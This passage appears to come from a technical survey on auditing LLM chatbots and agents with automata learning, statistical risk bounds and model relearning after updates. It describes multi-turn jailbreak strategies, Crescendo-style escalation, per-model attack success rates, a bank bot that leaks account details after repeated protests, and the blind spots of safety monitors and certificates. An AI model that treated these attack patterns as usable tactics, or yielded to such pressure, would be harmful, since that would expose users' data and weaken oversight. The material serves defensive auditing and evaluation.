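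| a random turn in the transcripts | 31.2 | 31.6 | 28.0 | 36.2 | 7.8 |
| transcripts and a summary of the graph | 41.0 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 37.4 | 4.2 |
| each node of the graph in turn | 46.0 | 42.6 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 8.6 |

Going through the graph's nodes covered the most boundaries for every agent, although for the telephone company's agent the lead over using transcripts alone was much smaller than the variation between repetitions. Showing the test writer the graph as a summary did not reliably help. The graph seems useful mainly because it makes the tool move on to a new place.

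The last column shows that tests at random turns revealed almost as many faults as AgentEval, although they covered the fewest boundaries. Tests written with the summary revealed the fewest faults. There were so few faults that chance may explain these differences, but the results give an auditor no reason to assume that a test suite that covers more boundaries finds more faults.

### The faults that AgentEval found and missed

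The auditor model attributed 150 failed runs to real faults, 69 in functional tests and 81 in boundary tests. Lin and colleagues checked these by hand and could confirm only 86, 43 from each type of test. The auditor was often wrong even though it had the source code. The false-alarm rates of 1% to 7% also depend on its labels, so they may be too low.

The confirmed faults are serious enough to justify the effort. When a customer asked the airline agent to cancel an $8,872 booking, the agent did so without asking for confirmation, so the customer's change of mind in the next message came too late. The telephone company's agent reactivated a suspended line without checking for unpaid bills. When a customer entered the wrong security details for a new debit card, the bank's agent revealed the correct ones. When someone claimed another customer's order, the shop's agent refused to help but revealed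 the owner's user ID, city and postcode. A mapper that looks for refusal phrases would have labelled that reply "refuse".

To measure how many faults the tool misses, the researchers planted some:

- They edited 89 transcripts so that the agent gave a wrong value or skipped a check. The judge noticed 74.3 on average, or 83%.
- They changed a rule in the instructions of 32 agents. The tests exposed 28.0, or 88%.
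- They made a tool return or store wrong data in 29 agents. The tests exposed 17.0, or 59%.

Faulty tools were harder to detect partly because the shop's agent often worked out the correct value from the conversation or passed the customer to a human. Both responses kept the customer safe but left the defect in place. No test through the chat window can detect a tool that refunds the wrong amount while the agent reports the right one.

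These rates are probably higher than an auditor should expect for unknown faults. The researchers planted each fault where an existing test had already worked correctly, and ran only the tests related to it. The rates therefore measure how often AgentEval notices a fault when a suitable test exists, not how often it writes such a test. The models also ran at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from replies. At normal settings, a test that reaches the bank bot's 2% fault once would miss it 98% of the time.

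### Models from recorded runs

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that learns passively from the records of an agent that tries to break into computers as a security test. The tool had records of 20 attempts on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines, with at most 20 steps per attempt. A language model sorted the agent's commands and the machine's responses into categories and merged categories that meant the same thing. An algorithm called Alergia then arranged the attempts in a tree and merged points from which they continued in similar ways. This produced a Markov chain for each machine. Two of the chains had 41 and 57 states.

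Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested whether the chains contained useful knowledge by giving them to weaker models. On its own, a 14-billion-parameter model broke into a machine in 1 of 60 attempts. When a program tracked the model's position in the chain and suggested one next step at a time, the model succeeded in 23 of 60. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 3 to 17. Hints that listed the whole usual path at once helped the larger model less and the smaller one not at all, so tracking the current state seems to have mattered.

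A chain can guide an agent well without being accurate enough for a certificate. Twenty runs of at most 20 steps contain at most 400 steps, or about seven per state of the 57-state chain. For one machine, every path in the model led to a successful break-in. But even if all 20 attempts had succeeded, the true rate of failed attempts could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, so 20 runs are far too few for an auditor looking for rare violations.

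In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used much more data, from 12 public collections of agent logs. Their alphabets had 6 to 42 symbols, mostly the names of tools the agent called. They merged all points that follow the same symbol, so each automaton had one state per symbol plus a starting state, for a total of 7 to 43 states. Each took at most about a tenth of a second to build.

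These automata could replay at least 99.7% of the steps in runs that the researchers had held back. For a set of customer-service agents, a single automaton built from the logs of four language models replayed every run from all four. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and instructions around a language model shape the automaton's structure more than the model does. If so, an auditor could reuse much of a state model when a company replaces only the language model. However, the automaton records little more than which tool calls can follow which, and two language models could share that structure but differ in how often they break a rule.

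The number of states also depends as much on the labels as on the agent. In the airline task, Cho and colleagues found 18 states with labels based on tool calls, while one of AgentEval's graphs for an airline agent from the same family of benchmarks had 46 nodes with labels based on the conversation. An auditor therefore can't use one study's state count as the bound *m* for a test suite with a different alphabet.

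The share of a run's steps that the automaton could replay was also a poor predictor of failure, no better than a coin toss, because failed runs use the same steps as successful ones. Other measurements worked much better, such as how often a run visited each state and how surprising its transitions were. On a benchmark with safety labels, a classifier that used these measurements ranked a random unsafe run above a random safe one 89% of the time.

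Early warnings were less impressive. For one coding agent, a simple monitor that raised an alarm about a third of the way through a run scored 0.904 on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed.

Cho and colleagues also give a bound on the data they need. To observe all *r* transitions with a probability of at least 1 − δ, when each occurs in at least a share *p* of runs, it is enough to record

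*N* = ln(*r*/δ) / *p*

independent runs. For the coding agent's 51 transitions, with *p* = 1% and δ = 5%, this is 693. An auditor could use the formula to certify that a log contains every common transition. It gives no protection against transitions rarer than *p*. The method even deletes most transitions that occur only once, to remove noise. If a bank's log contained a single improper disclosure, the cleaned model might not.

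The ProbGuard monitor also estimates risk from a Markov chain learned from recorded runs. According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, it relies on states defined in advance, whereas Alergia finds states by comparing what happens next. If the bank defined its states only by whether the customer had passed the identity check, ProbGuard would average the risk over all unverified customers. Most of them never protest twice, so it would greatly underestimate the risk for the few who do.

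### Can a chatbot answer a learner's queries?

The table compares the main experiments by what the learner could see and who chose the inputs.

| Study | Access | Choice of inputs | Alphabet | Learned model | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrasco and colleagues, GPT-2 | next-token probabilities | learner | 10 fields, 10 digits or 994 tokens | PDFA | comparison with samples from GPT-2 |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | possible next symbols | learner | symbols of 11 formal languages | finite automata | comparison with the known rules |
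| Lin and colleagues | chat only | exploring language model | labels for messages and replies | graphs with about 30 to 96 nodes | tests, scored with the source code |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | logs of commands and responses | none, passive | categories of commands and responses | Markov chains, two with 41 and 57 states | guidance for weaker models |
| Cho and colleagues | logs with tool calls | none, passive | 6 to 42 symbols | automata with 7 to 43 states | replay and prediction on new runs |

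None of the studies reported here ran L*-style learning on a deployed language-model chatbot and then tested the learned model for completeness. AgentEval comes closest in its access to the chatbot, but it chooses messages to find new behaviour, never to test whether two dialogue histories lead to the same state.

Lin and colleagues' reason for avoiding L* is that a conversational system does not answer membership and equivalence queries. They are too pessimistic about membership queries, because AgentEval's own two operations are enough for output queries, and repeating them gives an estimate of the probabilities of random replies, as in L*_MDP. They are right about equivalence queries, but no black box answers those, and tests can replace them.

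The two kinds of query take very different amounts of time. Suppose an airline agent has 20 states and an auditor uses ten abstract inputs. If L# needed between *kn* and 4*kn* queries, as it did for network protocols, learning would take 200 to 800 conversations. AgentEval's boundary testing of the airline agent ran roughly 70 sessions an hour, and at that pace learning would take at most half a day. A W-method suite that allows for one extra state would need up to 40,000 conversations, or about three and a half weeks.

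When a chatbot's replies vary randomly, each conversation has to be repeated, which multiplies both figures. Running each conversation 149 times, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a reply that occurs 2% of the time, would extend the learning to as much as ten weeks and the test suite to almost ten years.

The experiment looks feasible at temperature 0, where few repetitions may be needed. The τ³-bench agents would suit it because their source code is public, so researchers could plant faults that appear only after a particular series of messages. They could then count how many of these faults the complete test suite finds and how many AgentEval finds with the same number of conversations.

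## Can risk be bounded without a complete state model?

When a chatbot's replies are random, a complete test of a learned model could take almost ten years, as the airline example showed. An auditor who only wants to know how often customers will encounter a violation does not need the model. The auditor declares a usage distribution, runs whole conversations sampled from it, and counts those in which the safety monitor reports a violation. The count is valid regardless of how many states the chatbot has or whether its replies reveal them.

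Customers react to what they read, so a usage distribution is usually a rule for choosing each message based on the conversation so far. A language model playing a customer can follow such a rule. The rule must stay the same throughout the audit, and every session must begin with a proper reset. Any errors the judge makes in labeling the replies also carry over into the count.

### What 300 clean sessions prove

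Suppose a share *p* of all conversations in the usage distribution break the rule. As in Angluin's random equivalence tests, *n* independent conversations then all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* clean sessions, the auditor can reject every value of *p* that would have made such a result very unlikely, meaning less likely than some small α. The largest value that remains solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = α, so the upper limit is

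*p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

If none of 300 sessions breaks the rule, the auditor can say with 95% confidence (α = 0.05) that at most 0.99% of conversations do.

This is the simplest case of a method that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. If the auditor has seen some violations, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which seeing that many or fewer has probability α. For one violation in 300 sessions, the equation is

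(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ + 300 × *p* × (1 − *p*)²⁹⁹ = 0.05,

and the limit rises to about 1.6%.

Clopper and Pearson's full interval also has a lower limit and divides α equally between the two limits. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this two-sided form, which gives an upper limit of 1.2% for 300 clean sessions. A certificate should therefore state which form it uses.

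An auditor can quickly estimate an upper bound on the risk by dividing 3 by the number of clean sessions. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For example, a surgeon who has performed 100 operations without the complication can't rule out a 3% risk of it.

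A limit of 1% is weak for a busy chatbot, because it allows 10,000 violations in a million conversations. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean sessions. Jones, Tong and colleagues warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a model can behave safely in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They measure how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. They extrapolated that trend to forecast problems at up to 1,000 times the volume they had tested. The forecast is useful, but it is not a bound, because it relies on the trend continuing.

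The auditor also has to fix the number of sessions in advance and report every run. Suppose 1% of conversations break the rule. A run of 300 sessions then has about a 5% chance of being clean, which is the intended error rate. But if the auditor blames each failed run on a technical problem and starts again, the chance of getting a clean run within ten attempts is about 40%.

### When people depart from the distribution

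The limit applies only to the declared usage distribution. When customers rarely protest, *ppa* makes up only 0.5% of the original faulty bank bot's conversations, so a limit of 1% holds. If a forum post later makes *ppa* ten times as common, 5% of conversations will break the rule.

If the change in how likely conversations are is capped, the auditor can calculate how much the limit rises. When no conversation becomes more than ten times as likely as the auditor declared, the violation rate is at most ten times the old limit, or 10% here. If instead 2% of conversations come from people about whom the auditor knows nothing, the worst case is that all of those conversations break the rule, which raises the overall limit from 1% to about 3%. Neither calculation protects against one determined attacker.

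An auditor can respond by declaring several distributions, including some that imitate attackers, and bounding the risk under each.

### Conversations drawn from a graph of questions

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, bounds risk without a complete state model, using a framework called C3LLM. It draws 28 scenarios about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Each scenario has a target, such as instructions for making a toxin. For each target, language models wrote 100 related but less harmful questions, mostly about people or books connected with the subject.

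The questions are the nodes of a graph. An edge joins two questions if their similarity, which a small language model scores, lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so neighbours are related but not near-duplicates. A conversation consists of five different questions, and C3LLM has three families of distributions for choosing them:

- Random node picks questions without regard to the edges. In the main experiments, a text designed to get around safety training (a jailbreak) precedes each question with a probability of 20%.
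- Graph path follows the edges, so that each question leads naturally to the next. One version can end anywhere, and another must end at a question close to the target.
- Adaptive with rejection responds to the chatbot. After an answer it favours neighbours closer to the target, and after a refusal it favours neighbours further away.

Wang and colleagues tested each model on 272 specifications, four distributions for each of 68 scenarios, and sampled 50 conversations per specification. They used GPT-4o to judge whether any reply in a conversation revealed the target information, and calculated two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals. The table gives the median lower and upper limits for the cybercrime scenarios. All six models date from 2024 or 2025.

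| Model | Random node with jailbreaks | Path, any end | Path, end near target | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
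| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

The worst result, for DeepSeek-R1 with jailbreaks, corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the chemical and biological scenarios, with an interval of 0.1% to 10.6% under all four distributions.

The bounds depend heavily on the choice of distribution. Jailbreaks were most effective against DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large but least effective against Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b, which were more vulnerable to a coherent series of questions. An auditor who tested Claude only with jailbreaks would have reported an upper bound of about 20% for cybercrime, although its lower bound under two other distributions is almost as high.

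The results also support testing whole conversations. Models that refused a harmful question on its own often answered it when other questions came first, even unrelated ones. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower limit exceeded the share of harmful replies to single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of the 160 cybercrime specifications. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because a conversation with five questions has five chances to produce a harmful reply. If each question had a 20% chance of drawing one, five independent questions would have a 67% chance of drawing at least one. The lower limit exceeded the rate for fixed five-question conversations by more than five points in only 22 of the 160 specifications.

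### A high lower limit certifies danger

A lower limit of 72% is strong evidence that DeepSeek-R1 is unsafe under that distribution. Nova Premier's lower limit of zero does not show that it is safe, because that would require a low upper limit. With 50 sessions, the two-sided upper limit cannot fall below 7.1%, even if every session is clean. Lowering it to 1% would take 368 clean sessions for each specification.

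The medians also don't show the variation between scenarios, half of which have higher limits. With 272 intervals per model at 95% confidence, up to about 14 can be expected to miss the true value. The real number is probably smaller because Clopper-Pearson intervals are conservative, as Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. In that earlier work on biased replies, they also say that their specifications describe a model's average behaviour, not its worst. C3LLM's results also describe average behaviour, even though its questions imitate an attacker's.

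With access to the model's internals, an auditor can get a guaranteed lower limit on the risk by adding up the exact probabilities of harmful replies. To find such replies to a fixed prompt, Nazeri and colleagues treat all possible replies as a tree that branches at every token, and search the branches most likely to turn harmful. This can find very rare harmful replies that ordinary sampling misses, but it doesn't lower the upper limit.

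The nodes in C3LLM's graph are questions to ask, not states of the chatbot. The same five questions can leave a chatbot in different states, depending on how it answered, and the graph cannot represent this difference. Visiting every node would therefore show that the auditor had asked every question, but not how many of the chatbot's dialogue states the audit had reached.

An auditor who uses such distributions needs to publish them in a form that others can rerun. *Lumos* provides a programming language for this. Each specification is a short program that samples random parts of a graph, turns them into prompts and passes the judged replies to a method such as Clopper-Pearson. C3LLM's path distribution is one of its worked examples. In another, the small model Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information, with 95% confidence. A bank that thinks the auditor's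 simulated customers are too aggressive could change a few lines and rerun the audit.

### Multiplying safety from turn to turn

Sampling whole conversations bounds the average risk over the distribution they are drawn from. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tries to bound the worst case, which is the lowest probability that a chatbot stays safe for *k* turns, whichever messages an attacker picks from an allowed set.

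Let *p* now be the probability that the chatbot stays safe for one more turn, in the worst safe state and against the worst allowed message. The probability that it stays safe for *k* turns is then at least *p*^*k*. At *p* = 0.95, this lower bound is 60% after ten turns and 8% after 50.

Liu and colleagues propose two improvements. The first groups conversations into modes, which are a rough kind of dialogue state. A program turns each conversation so far into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm divides 500 safe conversations into, usually, four groups. Each mode gets its own worst-case safety rate, and so does each move from one mode to another. Multiplying the rates along a path gives a bound for that path, and the lowest value over all possible paths gives the guarantee. (If modes overlap, there is a further penalty.)

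In their example, a 20-turn conversation has a safety rate of 0.98 for each of the 17 turns within a mode and 0.7 for each of the three moves between modes. The product is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 24%, compared with 12% from the basic bound at *p* = 0.9. But the attacker can influence how often the conversation changes mode. With ten moves instead of three, the product falls to about 2%.

The state with the worst safety rate belongs to some mode, and that mode's rate can be no higher than *p* if the same messages are allowed there. The guarantee for a conversation that stays in this mode is therefore no better than *p*^*k*. Modes can help only when the conversation starts in another mode and an attacker can't move it to the weak one quickly.

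The second improvement, safety persistence, uses a safety margin, which is the distance between the current conversation and the nearest unsafe one. Persistence means that, from any safe state and against any allowed attacker, the next turn has a probability of at least β of both being safe and keeping at least a fixed fraction of the margin. Liu and colleagues prove that the chatbot then has a probability of at least β^*k* of staying safe for *k* turns. They present this as an improvement whenever β is greater than *p*.

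The persistence bound is correct but never better than the basic one. A turn that is safe and keeps its margin is also a safe turn, so it can't be more likely than a safe turn. This holds for every state and attacker, including the worst, and both definitions cover the same states and attackers. Therefore β ≤ *p*, and β^*k* ≤ *p*^*k*.

The gain over the basic bound disappears in the paper's own example. To keep a chatbot safe with a probability of 90%, the paper allows five turns with β = 0.98, compared with one turn with *p* = 0.9. But if β is 0.98, then *p* must be at least 0.98 too, so the basic bound also allows five turns. In the experiments, Llama 2 has β = 0.79 and *p* = 0.78. Such estimates use about 100 samples, so a difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

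Combining persistence with modes can't raise the bound above the one from modes alone, because the combined formula is that bound multiplied by β once for every change of mode. Yet for Llama 2 over five turns, Liu and colleagues report 36% for the combination and 34% for modes alone. The formulas can't produce both figures from the same inputs. They support the basic bound and, in favourable cases, an improvement from modes, but not the claimed gain from persistence.

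The table shows the results for all six models. The tests used prepared conversations that escalate step by step from a harmless question to a harmful one, in the style of the Crescendo attack.

| Model | Claimed bound, 5 turns | Basic bound, 5 turns | Safe in tests, 5 turns | Claimed bound, 10 turns | Safe in tests, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 44% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
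| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 35% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40% | 33% | 62% | 18% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 29% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 28% | 22% | 46% | 8% | 30% |

The chatbots were always safer in the tests than the claimed bound, but this does not confirm the bound, since a stronger attack might succeed more often. The formal guarantee also does not cover the escalating attack. Liu and colleagues state that the guarantee applies only to attackers who change at most five characters of a reference message, for instance by misspelling a word, so it does not cover an attacker who rephrases the request.

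Even for small edits, the inputs to the formulas are estimates. The theory requires the safety rate for the worst state and the worst edit, but the experiments use 100 random edits per mode and record the share of safe replies, which is closer to an average. Multiplying this rate across turns magnifies any error. If 90 of 100 replies are safe, the product over ten turns is 35%, but using the lower Clopper-Pearson limit of 82% reduces it to 14%.

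Counting whole conversations avoids the multiplication. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78 of 100 five-turn tests, so the Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower limit of about 69% on its probability of staying safe under that scripted attack. This limit is higher than the claimed 55% and does not depend on modes, but it covers only the one script.

### How much has the audit not yet seen?

A count of violations doesn't show whether the sessions are still reaching new dialogue states, which an auditor would like to know. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing, treating each test as a caught insect and each program path or other behaviour it triggers as a species.

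The main tool is the Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It puts the chance that the next test shows something new at

(number of species seen exactly once) / (number of tests).

Suppose an auditor has held 600 sessions and 12 abstract states have each appeared in only one of them. The estimated chance that the next session will show a new state is 12/600, or 2%. If the 12 states appeared in 12 different sessions, then each of those sessions contains a state that none of the other 599 does. The next session is in nearly the same position relative to the 600 already held, so it should show a new state about 2% of the time.

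The calculation is complicated because a session visits several states. One unusual conversation may open up a whole series of new states, all of which count as seen once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a long unexplored branch. The number of elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing formula gives 10.21. This can't be a probability, but it estimates the expected number of new elements in the next run.

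The remedy is to count the runs that contain at least one such element, which gives 3/100, or 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was one-fifth of Good-Turing's. Rare states in a chatbot probably also come in groups, since a conversation that reaches one late state is likely to reach its neighbours. If the 12 rare states all came from three long conversations, the estimate would fall from 2% to 0.5%.

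Both figures are estimates without a guarantee. An auditor who needs a firm limit can freeze the list of states after 600 sessions, run 300 more, and count how many contain a state not on the list. The Clopper-Pearson method uses that count to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain an unlisted state. If the count is zero, the limit is about 1%, with 95% confidence.

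Good-Turing also assumes that all sessions come from the same distribution. Many modern testing tools break this assumption by steering towards inputs that recently produced something new. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* explains why the remaining risk can't be estimated directly for such tools. In Böhme's experiments with one of them, however, the estimates improved as testing went on. An active learner steers its conversations too, so it is safest to estimate the chance of new states from a separate set of sessions.

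### New states and harmful states

The estimate gives every new state the same weight, so a 2% chance of reaching a new state does not mean a 2% chance of harm. The next new state might be a polite apology at an unusual point in the dialogue, while a state that occurs once in a million sessions might let a thief empty an account.

According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), when software testing has found no error, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes one. The first error would be new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general. The same applies to a chatbot if the auditor counts "violation" as one of the species. But if all 600 sessions were free of violations, the auditor can bound the risk directly at 0.5%, which is lower than the Good-Turing estimate of 2% and has a stated confidence level. The Good-Turing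 estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue exploring.

The estimate also depends on how the auditor defines a state. If every distinct transcript were a state, almost all would appear only once and the estimate would be close to 100%. If the auditor used the two-state hypothesis for the bank bot, 600 sessions would visit both states many times and the estimate would be zero. That hypothesis places the history *pp* in the "unverified" state, so a customer who protests twice would not count as reaching a new state, even though the next request would make the bot break the rule.

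### Using a learned model to choose the sessions

An incomplete state model can still make sampling much more efficient. The random bank bot, for example, discloses account details in response to 2% of requests after two protests. With the same customers as before, *ppa* makes up 0.5% of conversations, so one conversation in 10,000 breaks the rule. A sample of 300 sessions has a 3% chance of finding a violation, and raising that to 95% would take about 30,000 sessions. If a learned model suggests that two protests lead to an unusual state, the auditor can send *ppa* directly and reach 95% with 149 sessions. A model that merged the histories before and after the second protest would not reveal that state.

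The auditor can also use the model to divide the usage distribution into two groups, conversations that consist of *ppa* and all others. If 300 sessions from each group contain no violations, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that neither group has a violation rate above 1%. The same bound holds for any mixture of the two. The forum post that makes *ppa* more common would therefore no longer invalidate the certificate, provided that its readers use the auditor's wordings.

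This bound holds even if the learned model is wrong, because the model only determines the groups. A poor model wastes sessions on groups that don't matter. It can also leave a dangerous conversation in a large group of harmless ones, where the bound applies only to the group's average risk.

The auditor can also make suspicious messages more common and correct for this afterwards, instead of forming groups. If the simulated customers protest 50% of the time instead of 10%, ask for details 40% of the time and verify 10% of the time, the sequence *ppa* makes up 10% of sessions instead of 0.5%. Each violation found there then counts as one-twentieth of a violation. The auditor needs only the message probabilities for this correction, because the bot's reply probabilities are the same in both cases and cancel out. The chance of finding a violation in 300 sessions rises from 3% to 45%. But conversations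 with three identity checks become 64 times rarer, so a clean result would be much weaker evidence about them.

An auditor with access to the model itself might try to train a generator of rare violations. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for this. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples normally until it has real examples of the behaviour and then fine-tunes the model on them. This baseline can show an auditor what a known kind of violation looks like in other situations, but it needs some violations to start.

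For longer conversations, the learned model can supply a whole strategy, as in the probabilistic black-box checking of Shijubo and colleagues. Their method follows the conversation in the learned model and uses the model's state in place of the system's, whereas some competing methods learn a strategy directly on the system and need to see its current state. They also found that the way the learner explores affects the strategy it finds. A rival method often got stuck with a poor strategy because it mostly repeated its best one so far, while L*_MDP tried to learn the transitions from every state.

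The auditor should measure a strategy's success rate on different sessions from those used to choose it. Suppose 20 strategies each cause a violation in 1% of sessions, and the auditor tries each one in 100 sessions. There is about an 80% chance that the best of them will show a rate of 3% or more by luck.

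## Can the model be kept up to date when the chatbot changes?

Measuring a strategy on fresh sessions works only if the same chatbot answers them. Changing the language model, hidden instructions, tools or filters creates a new, untested system. Suppose an auditor has certified the bank's repaired bot with the 135 conversations. The bank then adds a line to the hidden instructions telling the bot to be more accommodating to customers who keep complaining. Enough complaints may now lead to a disclosure again, and the 135 old transcripts can't rule this out.

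Companies don't always announce or even notice such changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on X, ran with altered hidden instructions because of rogue employees or bad updates. It also cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

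### Replaying the old tests

The old model can still guide the tests of the new version. Groce, Peled and Yannakakis (2006), in *Adaptive Model Checking*, describe how:

1. As in black-box checking, the tester looks for a violation in the model, here the old one, and replays it on the new version. A confirmed violation ends the search.
2. Otherwise, L* starts with a table that already has the old model's access sequences as upper rows and its separating suffixes as columns.
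3. The learner fills in every entry by querying the new version. It copies no old replies.
4. L* then continues as usual, and the tester can compare the resulting hypothesis with the new version using the W-method.

For the original bank bot, the old upper rows are the empty history, *v* and *p*, and the columns are *a*, *v*, *p* and *pa*. Refilling the table takes 21 conversations with 67 messages, while the first run took 31 conversations with 90 messages. If the bot hasn't changed, the learner recovers all three states without a counterexample. Groce and colleagues prove that this works for any system that still matches its old model, and that either the old rows or the old columns alone are enough.

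Suppose the bank's repair only raises the number of protests before the bot gives in from two to three. The table has a row for *pp* and a column for *pa*, so the 21 conversations include *pppa*, which ends in a disclosure. L* starting from scratch would have stopped at the two-state hypothesis again and needed a counterexample. But if the new bot gives in after four protests, all 21 conversations give the same results as they would for a bot with no fault. The auditor would find this fault only with further tests, such as the 135 conversations that allow for five states.

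Groce and colleagues made small changes to two models of a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent, then tried the method on the changed models. The table shows the time in seconds to check each of two rules.

| System and rule | From scratch | Old access sequences | Old suffixes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 529 states, first rule | 1,234 | 423 | 682 | 195 |
| 529 states, second rule | 934 | 424 | 674 | 198 |
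| 136 states, first rule | 913 | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| 136 states, second rule | 13,917 | 14 | 14 | 7 |

The changes favoured the method because they left the number of states the same. The adaptive search also found longer violations, which would take a person longer to read. For the second rule on the larger system, its violation had 539 steps, compared with 113 for learning from scratch.

If an update removes a transition or redirects it to a different old state, the old suffixes will often reveal the change. New states are harder to learn, because the old suffixes may not distinguish them from one another or from the old states.

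### When the old access sequences stop working

In Groce and colleagues' worst case, the system works as before, except that users must first enter a security code. The equivalent for the bank bot would be a new version that answers nothing until the customer accepts the terms of use (input *t*). The old access sequences would then all lead to the same request to accept the terms.

Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning*, deal with this by comparing states by their behaviour, regardless of how the learner reached them. Their algorithm, AL#, builds on L# and matches a new state with an old one if, for inputs that both versions share, the old model predicts every reply recorded so far from the new state.

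After *t*, the bank bot refuses a request, confirms an identity check and apologises for a protest, so this state matches both "locked" and "loosened" in the old model. The learner sends *tpa* to tell them apart. The bot refuses, so only "locked" still matches. In the old model, a protest leads from "locked" to "loosened", so the learner sends *tppa* to check whether it still does. If the old fault remains, the bot discloses the account details.

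Exact matches are rare after a larger update, so AL# can instead choose the old state that predicts the largest share of the recorded replies. It can also use several old models at once, such as those of the chatbot's last three versions.

Kruger and colleagues altered six protocol models in 14 ways, then used AL# to learn the altered models with the originals as guides. Depending on the alteration, L# needed between 1.5 and about 90 times as many inputs as AL#, including those for testing hypotheses. One of the hardest alterations joined the original model to a copy with random transitions. AL# used 141 million inputs across all runs with only the original as a guide, and 35 million when the random copy was added as a second guide.

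A badly outdated model can waste queries. If the new system has *n* states and *k* inputs, and the old model has *o* states, using the old model adds *kno* + *no*² to the worst-case bound for L#. With 20 states in each version and 10 inputs, this adds 12,000 output queries to the 4,000 from L#'s main term, *kn*². But the old model is only used to choose queries, so it can't put a wrong reply into the new model.

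Neither method shortens the final test, because the new hypothesis needs its own complete test suite. For the airline agent with 20 states, an auditor would have to run up to 40,000 test conversations again, even if relearning the model required none.

### Learning while the system runs

A learner can keep working after the system goes into use, instead of waiting for a new version. Frohme and colleagues describe this lifelong learning in LearnLib. A monitoring program compares the running system's replies with the hypothesis and passes any mismatch to the learner as a counterexample. The learner then resumes where it stopped. The program may detect a mismatch only after days of operation, so Frohme and colleagues use the TTT algorithm, which handles very long counterexamples well.

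For a chatbot, such a program could read customers' conversations and find states the auditor never thought to test. The bank would have to provide those conversations, and the mapper would have to label whatever customers write.

A mismatch may also mean that the system has changed and its new replies contradict the old ones. Ferreira and colleagues' framework repairs the stored observations after a conflict, and it offers two rules for choosing which reply to keep. Keeping the most frequent reply suits random noise but works badly after an update. If the framework had stored 149 refusals of *ppa*, the updated chatbot would have to disclose details about 149 times before the model changed. Keeping the most recent reply avoids this delay.

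Even then, the framework discards only the replies that conflict with a new test result. It keeps the rest, although they came from the old version. An auditor should therefore record which version gave each reply and count only the current version's replies as evidence. Ferreira and colleagues tested the framework on noise and left tests on real changing systems to future work.

Like black-box checking, incremental learning-based testing, which Karl Meinke and Muddassar Sindhu published in 2011, uses violations found in the growing hypothesis as the next tests. LBTest, a tool from KTH in Stockholm, reaches its verdict by comparing the predicted outputs with the observed ones. Meinke (2015) lists as an advantage that the model is "always synchronised to actual code". This can be true only of behaviour that the tests have reached since the last change. If an update affects what happens after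 four protests and no test goes that far, the model is out of date.

### What old results are worth when replies are random

The savings and proofs for adaptive learning apply to deterministic systems. When replies are random, L*_MDP could still sensibly start from the old access sequences and suffixes. But the auditor can no longer tell from a single reply whether a transition has changed, and has to estimate its frequencies again.

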